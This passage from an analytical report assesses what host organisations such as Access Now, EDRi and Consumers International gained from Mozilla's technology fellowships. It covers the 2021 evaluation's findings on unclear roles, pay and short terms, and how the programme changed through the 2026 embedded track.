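In Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, Leufer connects the essays to the organization's work in Brussels. In 2020 the European Commission was consulting on a white paper that would lead to a law on AI. Access Now made six recommendations, including a ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights. Leufer's essay on regulation answered companies' objection that such rules would kill innovation. His essay on ethics guidelines took up a criticism that Fanny Hidvégi, the Access Now manager who guided the project, had been making as a member of the Commission's expert group on AI.

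The site clearly supported the same arguments as the lobbying, but that does not show that it changed EU policy. Leufer gives no example of an official or legislator using it, and he describes Access Now's existing work as a source for AI Myths. There is better evidence that journalists noticed the site. Mozilla's autumn 2020 updates listed coverage of the site or its author in ZDNet, The Next Web and several other outlets, much of it prompted by an opinion piece the *Guardian* had published as the work of an AI model. Euractiv, which covers EU politics, also featured Leufer in an article on the Commission's digital plans.

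In June 2020, during the fellowship, Access Now gave an expert opinion in a Brazilian case over cameras in the São Paulo metro, whose software supposedly predicted passengers' emotions, age and gender. Access Now argued that there is no scientific basis for reading emotion from faces and that software cannot detect gender from video. Leufer cites the case to illustrate one of his myths, but does not say whether he helped write the opinion.

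Access Now's most lasting gain was Leufer, who joined its staff after his ten months as a fellow. Its page *Daniel Leufer* lists him as senior policy analyst and lead on emerging technologies in Brussels, and includes an article on AI in warfare from June 2026. But the latest news item on the AI Myths website's home page dates from October 2020, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Myths* (2022), a directory entry last updated in July 2026, marks the project as "put to rest".

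### Border technology at EDRi

Petra Molnar, EDRi's hosted fellow, worked on a subject that EDRi had not asked for. The network had wanted someone for its policy team, ideally with skills such as data analysis, web development or campaigning. Molnar was a lawyer and anthropologist who had co-written *Bots at the Gate*, a report on how automated decision-making in Canada's immigration and refugee system affects human rights.

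At EDRi she set out to investigate how governments use AI, biometrics (identification by physical features such as faces or fingerprints) and surveillance to control migration. She and EDRi also planned to propose rules specific to migration and to write legal education materials for the public. Her project dealt more directly than any other in the cohort with decisions by public authorities that can change someone's life.

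Molnar published some of her work while Europe was closing its borders against COVID-19. During the pandemic she wrote an article from a refugee camp for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and Mozilla listed it in late 2020. A Euractiv article on surveillance at sea and the EU's new migration pact also featured her. That November she took part in the launch of a UN report on discrimination at borders and of the Migration and Technology Monitor.

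EDRi gained an expert in an area it had not requested, which is one reason to let fellows propose their own subjects. Mozilla's updates give much less information about what the network kept from the fellowship. They list the articles and the launch as Molnar's activities, without mentioning EDRi's part in them or whether Molnar and EDRi finished the rules and educational materials they had planned.

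### The remaining hosts

DataEthics, a Danish group that promotes responsible uses of data, wanted standards for AI in particular industries and perhaps a public guide to best practice. Lapenta, a professor who also worked on technical standards for AI, planned such a guide for financial technology. In October 2020 he and DataEthics held a two-day European forum on AI and data ethics. Mozilla's updates from that autumn do not mention the guide, so the only gains on record for DataEthics are Lapenta's temporary help and the forum.

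Consumers International, a federation of more than 200 consumer groups, hosted Kingaby and wanted a framework that could inform AI standards and the testing of products before sale. Kingaby took on the narrower subject of advertising and in 2020 launched *AI & Advertising, A Consumer Perspective*. The publication could contribute to a general framework but could not replace one, because it covered only one use of AI.

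At the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism and other hatred, Bevensee built a software tool for mapping networks of Twitter accounts during the 2020 US election. The tool fitted the host's request for work on online hate better than it fitted Mozilla's theme. Winger-Bearskin's project at MIT, Wampum.codes, drew on Indigenous traditions for a model of ethical software development, although the studio had mainly wanted technical and strategic help with deepfakes.

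The plans at WITNESS and Derechos Digitales were closer to the theme. Mortada planned to study whether platforms apply different standards when they remove content from North Africa and West Asia, and what agreements they have with governments there. Lemos de Souza planned to include automated decision-making in research meant to help the public recognize and combat misinformation. In 2020, Derechos Digitales also helped launch PubliElectoral, an app that collects information about election advertising on Facebook, but Mozilla lists it as the host's work and does not connect it with the fellow.

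## What did hosts gain, and what went wrong?

The 2021 evaluation is the main source on how hosts in general experienced the fellowships. Mozilla commissioned it in November 2020 from Simply Secure, a design research organization now called Superbloom. The Mozilla Foundation says a grant from Ford, which also helped fund the fellowships, made the evaluation possible. Superbloom discloses that it had worked with Mozilla on earlier projects and that its executive director, Georgia Bullen, had mentored a fellow while working at the Open Technology Institute, one of the first six hosts. Superbloom still criticized the programme at length, so these ties are more a reason to check the praise than the complaints.

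### Who answered

The evaluation covers Mozilla's fellowships and awards from the beginning of 2016 to mid-2020. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021), Simply Secure reports 84 responses to three surveys: 62 from fellows and award winners, 15 from people who follow Mozilla's work, and 7 from host organizations. The evaluation lists 49 hosts across all tracks, so about one in seven responded.

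Simply Secure also held 47 anonymous interviews, but did not publish how many were with hosts. It sorted interviewees into current and former fellows and award winners (22), Mozilla staff (15), and funders and other "stakeholders" (15). The groups add up to 52, perhaps because some people belonged to more than one. Thirty-two interviewees were in North America, three in Africa and two in South America.

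Mozilla had hoped to learn whether hosted fellowships achieved more or less than independent ones, but the Mozilla Foundation's *Participant Experience* (2021) reports that its sample was not representative enough to answer that. The evaluators also did not compare hosts with similar groups that had no fellow, or measure what a host could do before its fellow arrived and after the fellow left. Mozilla's records were incomplete, and some contact details for past participants were out of date.

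The evaluation is therefore better evidence of problems than of gains. One fellow's account can show that something can go wrong in a placement, though not how often, whereas finding out whether a host gained technical capacity would require measuring it.

### What hosts gained

In the Mozilla Foundation's *Host Organizations* (2021), Simply Secure reports that hosts increased their technical capacity when their goals and priorities matched the fellow's. The report does not name these hosts or describe anything they became able to do. Hosts' staff and the communities they served were also sometimes the first users of a fellow's technology. This probably helped the fellow at least as much as the host, since a developer needs early users with real problems.

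The evaluators also found that placements drew some fellows into public interest work. One host said of a fellow from commercial software: "Before he was just a developer. Now he's an advocate and a developer."

The Mozilla Foundation gives five examples of fellows who went on to leading roles, but two of them, Terah Lyons and Amba Kak, were independent policy fellows. A third, the digital security trainer Matt Mitchell, was at ColorOfChange in 2016 and had become a technology fellow at Ford by 2021. That was good for Mitchell and Ford, but it shows little about what ColorOfChange gained.

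Byrd and Rankin (2021) make the boldest claim about hosts in *Executive Summary*, where they write that "in many cases" organizations changed their internal structure because of what they had learned from the programme. Their longer account gives two examples. Amnesty's technology division has a doubtful link to the fellowship, and Ford, which created its own technology fellowship, was not a host.

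### Unclear roles and isolated fellows

Mozilla, the hosts and the fellows often had different ideas of what a fellow was supposed to do. Some hosts treated fellows as ordinary staff and gave them tasks that left little time for their projects. Others assumed that anyone Mozilla had chosen must be an expert who didn't need guidance. Fellows also had to find time for conferences, training and Mozilla's own projects.

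The funders had known about this since the first year. In 2016 the Ford Foundation said it would work harder to agree on goals and a definition of success for each placement, and to define how fellows should divide their time between the host and the cohort. It observed that expectations were often misaligned at organizations that had never worked with technologists. These organizations had the most to gain from a fellow, so the problem was likely to get worse as the programme expanded beyond internet policy groups.

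Mozilla had also noticed that fellows wanted to start building things, while hosts preferred a longer period of analysis. It thought both sides should compromise. It also wanted closer links among the hosts, and in 2016 it brought them together for two days before their fellows started.

These efforts did not solve the problem. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Program Structure* (2021), a 2019 fellow says that Mozilla "needs to sit down and think about what a successful project is". The foundation's *Internal Mozilla Structures and Strategy* reports that Mozilla's staff gave the evaluators a variety of answers when asked what the programme was for.

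Simply Secure's suggested remedy, presented in *Key Opportunities* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), is a working agreement and a "job description" for each hosted fellow, with regular check-ins written into the grant agreement. This would take little effort and would probably prevent many disputes, but placements could become less inventive if hosts wrote the descriptions too narrowly to allow projects like Petra Molnar's at EDRi.

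Unclear roles also contributed to isolation. Some fellows had moved to a new city or country for the placement and then got little guidance from the host or Mozilla. The evaluators suggested that senior staff at the host act as mentors. Hosts were already supposed to provide a mentor in the early years, so the harder problem is paying for the mentor's time. Simply Secure acknowledged that hosts might need extra support and that this could affect how Mozilla funded its programmes.

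### Pay, code and time

Some stipends were much higher than the salaries of the fellows' colleagues. This caused tension, and some hosts thought the higher pay entitled them to give the fellow more work. The evaluators say Mozilla had "largely" dealt with the problem but don't explain how. It is hard to remove entirely, because a stipend that competes even modestly with technology salaries will look generous at a small charity.

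Fellows were also unsure what would happen to their work. Some asked who would own their code and make decisions about it once the funding ended. One 2017 fellow, whose relationship with the host had broken down, never saw the project's data or found out whether the project had made a difference. The host and others could keep using code that fellows had published openly, but someone still has to fix security faults, pay for servers and help users, and an open licence doesn't assign those tasks to anyone.

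The people Simply Secure interviewed said fellowships of ten months to a year were often too short. They thought two years might work better, with the first for building something and making contacts, and the second for improving it and tracking the results. Fellows also said they had to start planning their next step six months before the end, which is only four months into a ten-month fellowship. Some hosted fellows felt they had been given a "fake job" that left them stranded when it ended.

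Ford called ten months "relatively short" in 2016, but fellowships for cohort members still lasted ten to twelve months when Mozilla supplied its figures for the evaluation. Simply Secure recommended planning for each fellow's departure before the fellowship began and setting up an alumni network. Both would help fellows find work, but a host that couldn't afford a technologist would still lose its fellow. Superbloom has since pointed out that people leaving these programmes have little follow-on funding, and that companies recruit more of them and pay better.

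Hosts also "implored" Mozilla to focus on small organizations, where a fellow could make a large difference, rather than well-resourced ones, where the fellow might get lost. The hosts were anonymous, so some may have been small organizations arguing for their own interests. Their reasoning is still sound, because one technologist adds much more to a staff of ten than to a staff of several hundred. But a small host has fewer people to mentor a fellow and is less likely to be able to hire one afterwards.

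### How Mozilla responded

In *Management Response*, Byrd and Rankin (2021) interviewed the two Mozilla managers who had commissioned the evaluation: J. Bob Alotta, who ran the foundation's global programmes, and Hanan Elmasu, who directed the fellowships and awards. Elmasu said Mozilla was preparing an alumni programme and an "accompaniment strategy" to keep fellows better connected and equipped. It was also adding technical expertise to the team and hiring a communications officer. Alotta wanted to think about how to support fellows at organizations whose main concern was a form of social justice other than digital rights.

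This dealt with isolation and the sudden end of fellowships more than with the problems between fellows and hosts. When Byrd and Rankin asked for one immediate change, Alotta named a strategy on diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither manager discussed stipends, the ownership of code or working agreements with hosts. The Mozilla Foundation introduced job descriptions that year and invited applicants to propose their own timelines, but only for senior fellows, who work alongside Mozilla's staff.

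### The Tech + Society Fellowship

Mozilla began changing the model before it commissioned the evaluation. In October 2020 it and Ford launched the Tech + Society Fellowship, whose first ten fellows worked with organizations in Mexico, Brazil, Kenya, India, Lebanon and Jordan. The programme ran until late 2022, and its length of about two years was close to what earlier fellows had wanted.

Most of the hosts were not digital rights groups. They included FASE, a 60-year-old community-organizing group in Brazil; the Poverty Eradication Network in Kenya; and the Mahila SEWA Trust in India, where the fellow was to help plan digital services and training for 1.7 million members. The Mozilla Foundation also placed Jessica Chemali at Legal Agenda in Lebanon, where Chemali was already deputy executive director. An insider already knows how the host works and has a reason to stay, but the host doesn't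 gain a new colleague.

The Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowship Learnings* describes three kinds of extra support. A consultant organized peer support, fellows taught each other, and Mozilla set aside money for follow-up work after the fellowship, based on a plan that each fellow wrote with the host. The follow-up money was the most direct attempt yet to deal with what happens to the host when a fellow leaves.

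Much of the fellows' work was basic but useful. Brian Obilo, a security engineer, supported the digital strategy of the Katiba Institute in Kenya, and Amarela, a researcher and trainer, taught digital security at FASE. Some hosts used their fellow's expertise to improve their online communications and fundraising. Only the announced plan of Tarcízio Silva, at Ação Educativa in Brazil, mentioned algorithmic harm. An organization may well need secure email before it can investigate an algorithm, but securing its email does not automatically lead to such an investigation.

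An outside firm, Maendeleo, evaluated the programme after it ended, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowships in the Global South* summarizes the lessons. Mozilla had hoped to create a "third space" where technologists and civil society would meet, but found that one already existed. Some fellows and hosts had struggled to work together, so Mozilla wanted better matching and "clear and realistic expectations". Ford's lesson from 2016 was much the same. There were also language barriers with some hosts in Latin America and Africa. Mozilla gives two examples of hosts strengthening their systems, one for digital access to human rights resources and the other for protecting community data. Mozilla does not report what came of the follow-up plans.

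At least one fellow from this cohort now works on algorithmic accountability. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* lists Reem Almasri, who had worked with Febrayer, a network of independent Arab media, among the journalists the center is supporting in 2026–27. Almasri is reporting for the Jordanian magazine 7iber, a workplace from before the Mozilla fellowship. As with Mitchell, the clearest benefit is to the fellow's career and the wider field.

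The second cohort began in August 2024. The Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship* described fellows as "strategy partners", implying that hosts should not treat them as extra staff. It lists ten fellows and names hosts for nine of them. None of these organizations had hosted in 2020, so Mozilla was again choosing new hosts rather than giving earlier ones a second fellow.

Several of these fellows live in a different country from their host, although Mozilla says they work with hosts in their home countries. Priya Goswami is in Hong Kong and works with SOPPECOM, an environmental group in India, while Virginia Brussa is in Argentina and works with GIRE, a reproductive rights group in Mexico. Mozilla offered no relocation money. Remote work makes it easier to find a good match, but harder for a fellow to notice what colleagues need.

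### Staff cuts and the 2026 embedded track

About three months into the second cohort, the Mozilla Foundation cut its workforce by 30 per cent. heise online's *Mozilla cuts 30 percent of its workforce* cites an estimate of 35 to 40 jobs out of 120. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the foundation's executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff on 30 October 2024 that the advocacy and global programmes divisions were closing. Alotta had led global programmes in 2021, when the division included the fellowships.

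The fellowships survived. Mozilla kept listing the second cohort as its current fellows and opened nominations for a new round in November 2025. It is harder to judge whether the remaining staff could give fellows and hosts the support that Alotta and Elmasu had promised.

The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered up to ten places, split between independent fellows and an embedded track that changed several terms.

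| | Tech + Society, 2024–26 | Embedded track, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 to 24 months | 12 months |
| Stipend | $60,000 a year, plus personal supplements | $75,000 |
| Project money | Separate funding for projects and work with the host | $25,000 |
| Choice of subject | Must suit the host's mission and the fellow's interests | Host sets the problem, and the fellow designs a project to address it |
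| Rights in the work | Open licences | Fellow owns the work and releases it under open licences |

Seven hosts each set a problem. The Arab Reform Initiative, a think tank that also hosted in 2024–26, wanted to know who owns and profits from surveillance systems in the Middle East and North Africa. Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts and crimes using public sources, wanted someone to look for security risks in the tools such investigators use. SMEX, a digital rights group, asked for research on who controls digital infrastructure in West Asia and North Africa. Open Supply Hub asked for work on the data that grassroots trade unions need. The Unitary Foundation wanted open-source tools for quantum computing, which has little to do with rights work.

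Baraza Media Lab in Kenya asked for a project on how AI affects African journalism, including the risk of bias. It was the only host whose problem centred on AI, although "auditing AI systems" was one of the six subjects Mozilla chose for the whole fellowship.

Setting the problem in advance is the best solution so far to the confusion over roles. Applicants know what the host wants, hosts have agreed to provide mentoring, and the two refine the project together in the first weeks. A host can still ask for help with other work, but the fellow has a reason to refuse. The ownership rule also settles who controls the code.

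The twelve-month term is a step backwards, because earlier fellows had found that too short and Mozilla offered at least six months more in 2024. Mozilla gives no reason for the change, though it may have wanted to fund more placements with the same money. The gap with local salaries may also remain, since the stipend is the same $75,000 in Kenya and Brazil as in the United States. Independent fellows receive $100,000, so the more experienced technologists Mozilla seeks for that track have a financial reason not to join a host.

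It is too early to say how the embedded track works in practice. Mozilla planned to announce the fellows in June 2026, but in late July the Mozilla Foundation's main fellowship page, *Supporting tech's next leaders*, still listed only the 2025 fellows. In August, the call for nominations still listed June as the announcement date. It is therefore unclear who the 2026 fellows are or whether all seven hosts received one.

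The new terms do least to help hosts keep what they gained after the funding ends. Instituto Fogo Cruzado, a Brazilian group that tracks armed violence, asked for software to collect records of police violence from websites so that it could expand its monitoring from four state capitals to all 27. Such software tends to stop working when a website changes its layout. An open licence would let Fogo Cruzado use and alter the code, but the group would need someone with the skill to repair it, and Mozilla's call offers hosts no money for that after the first year.
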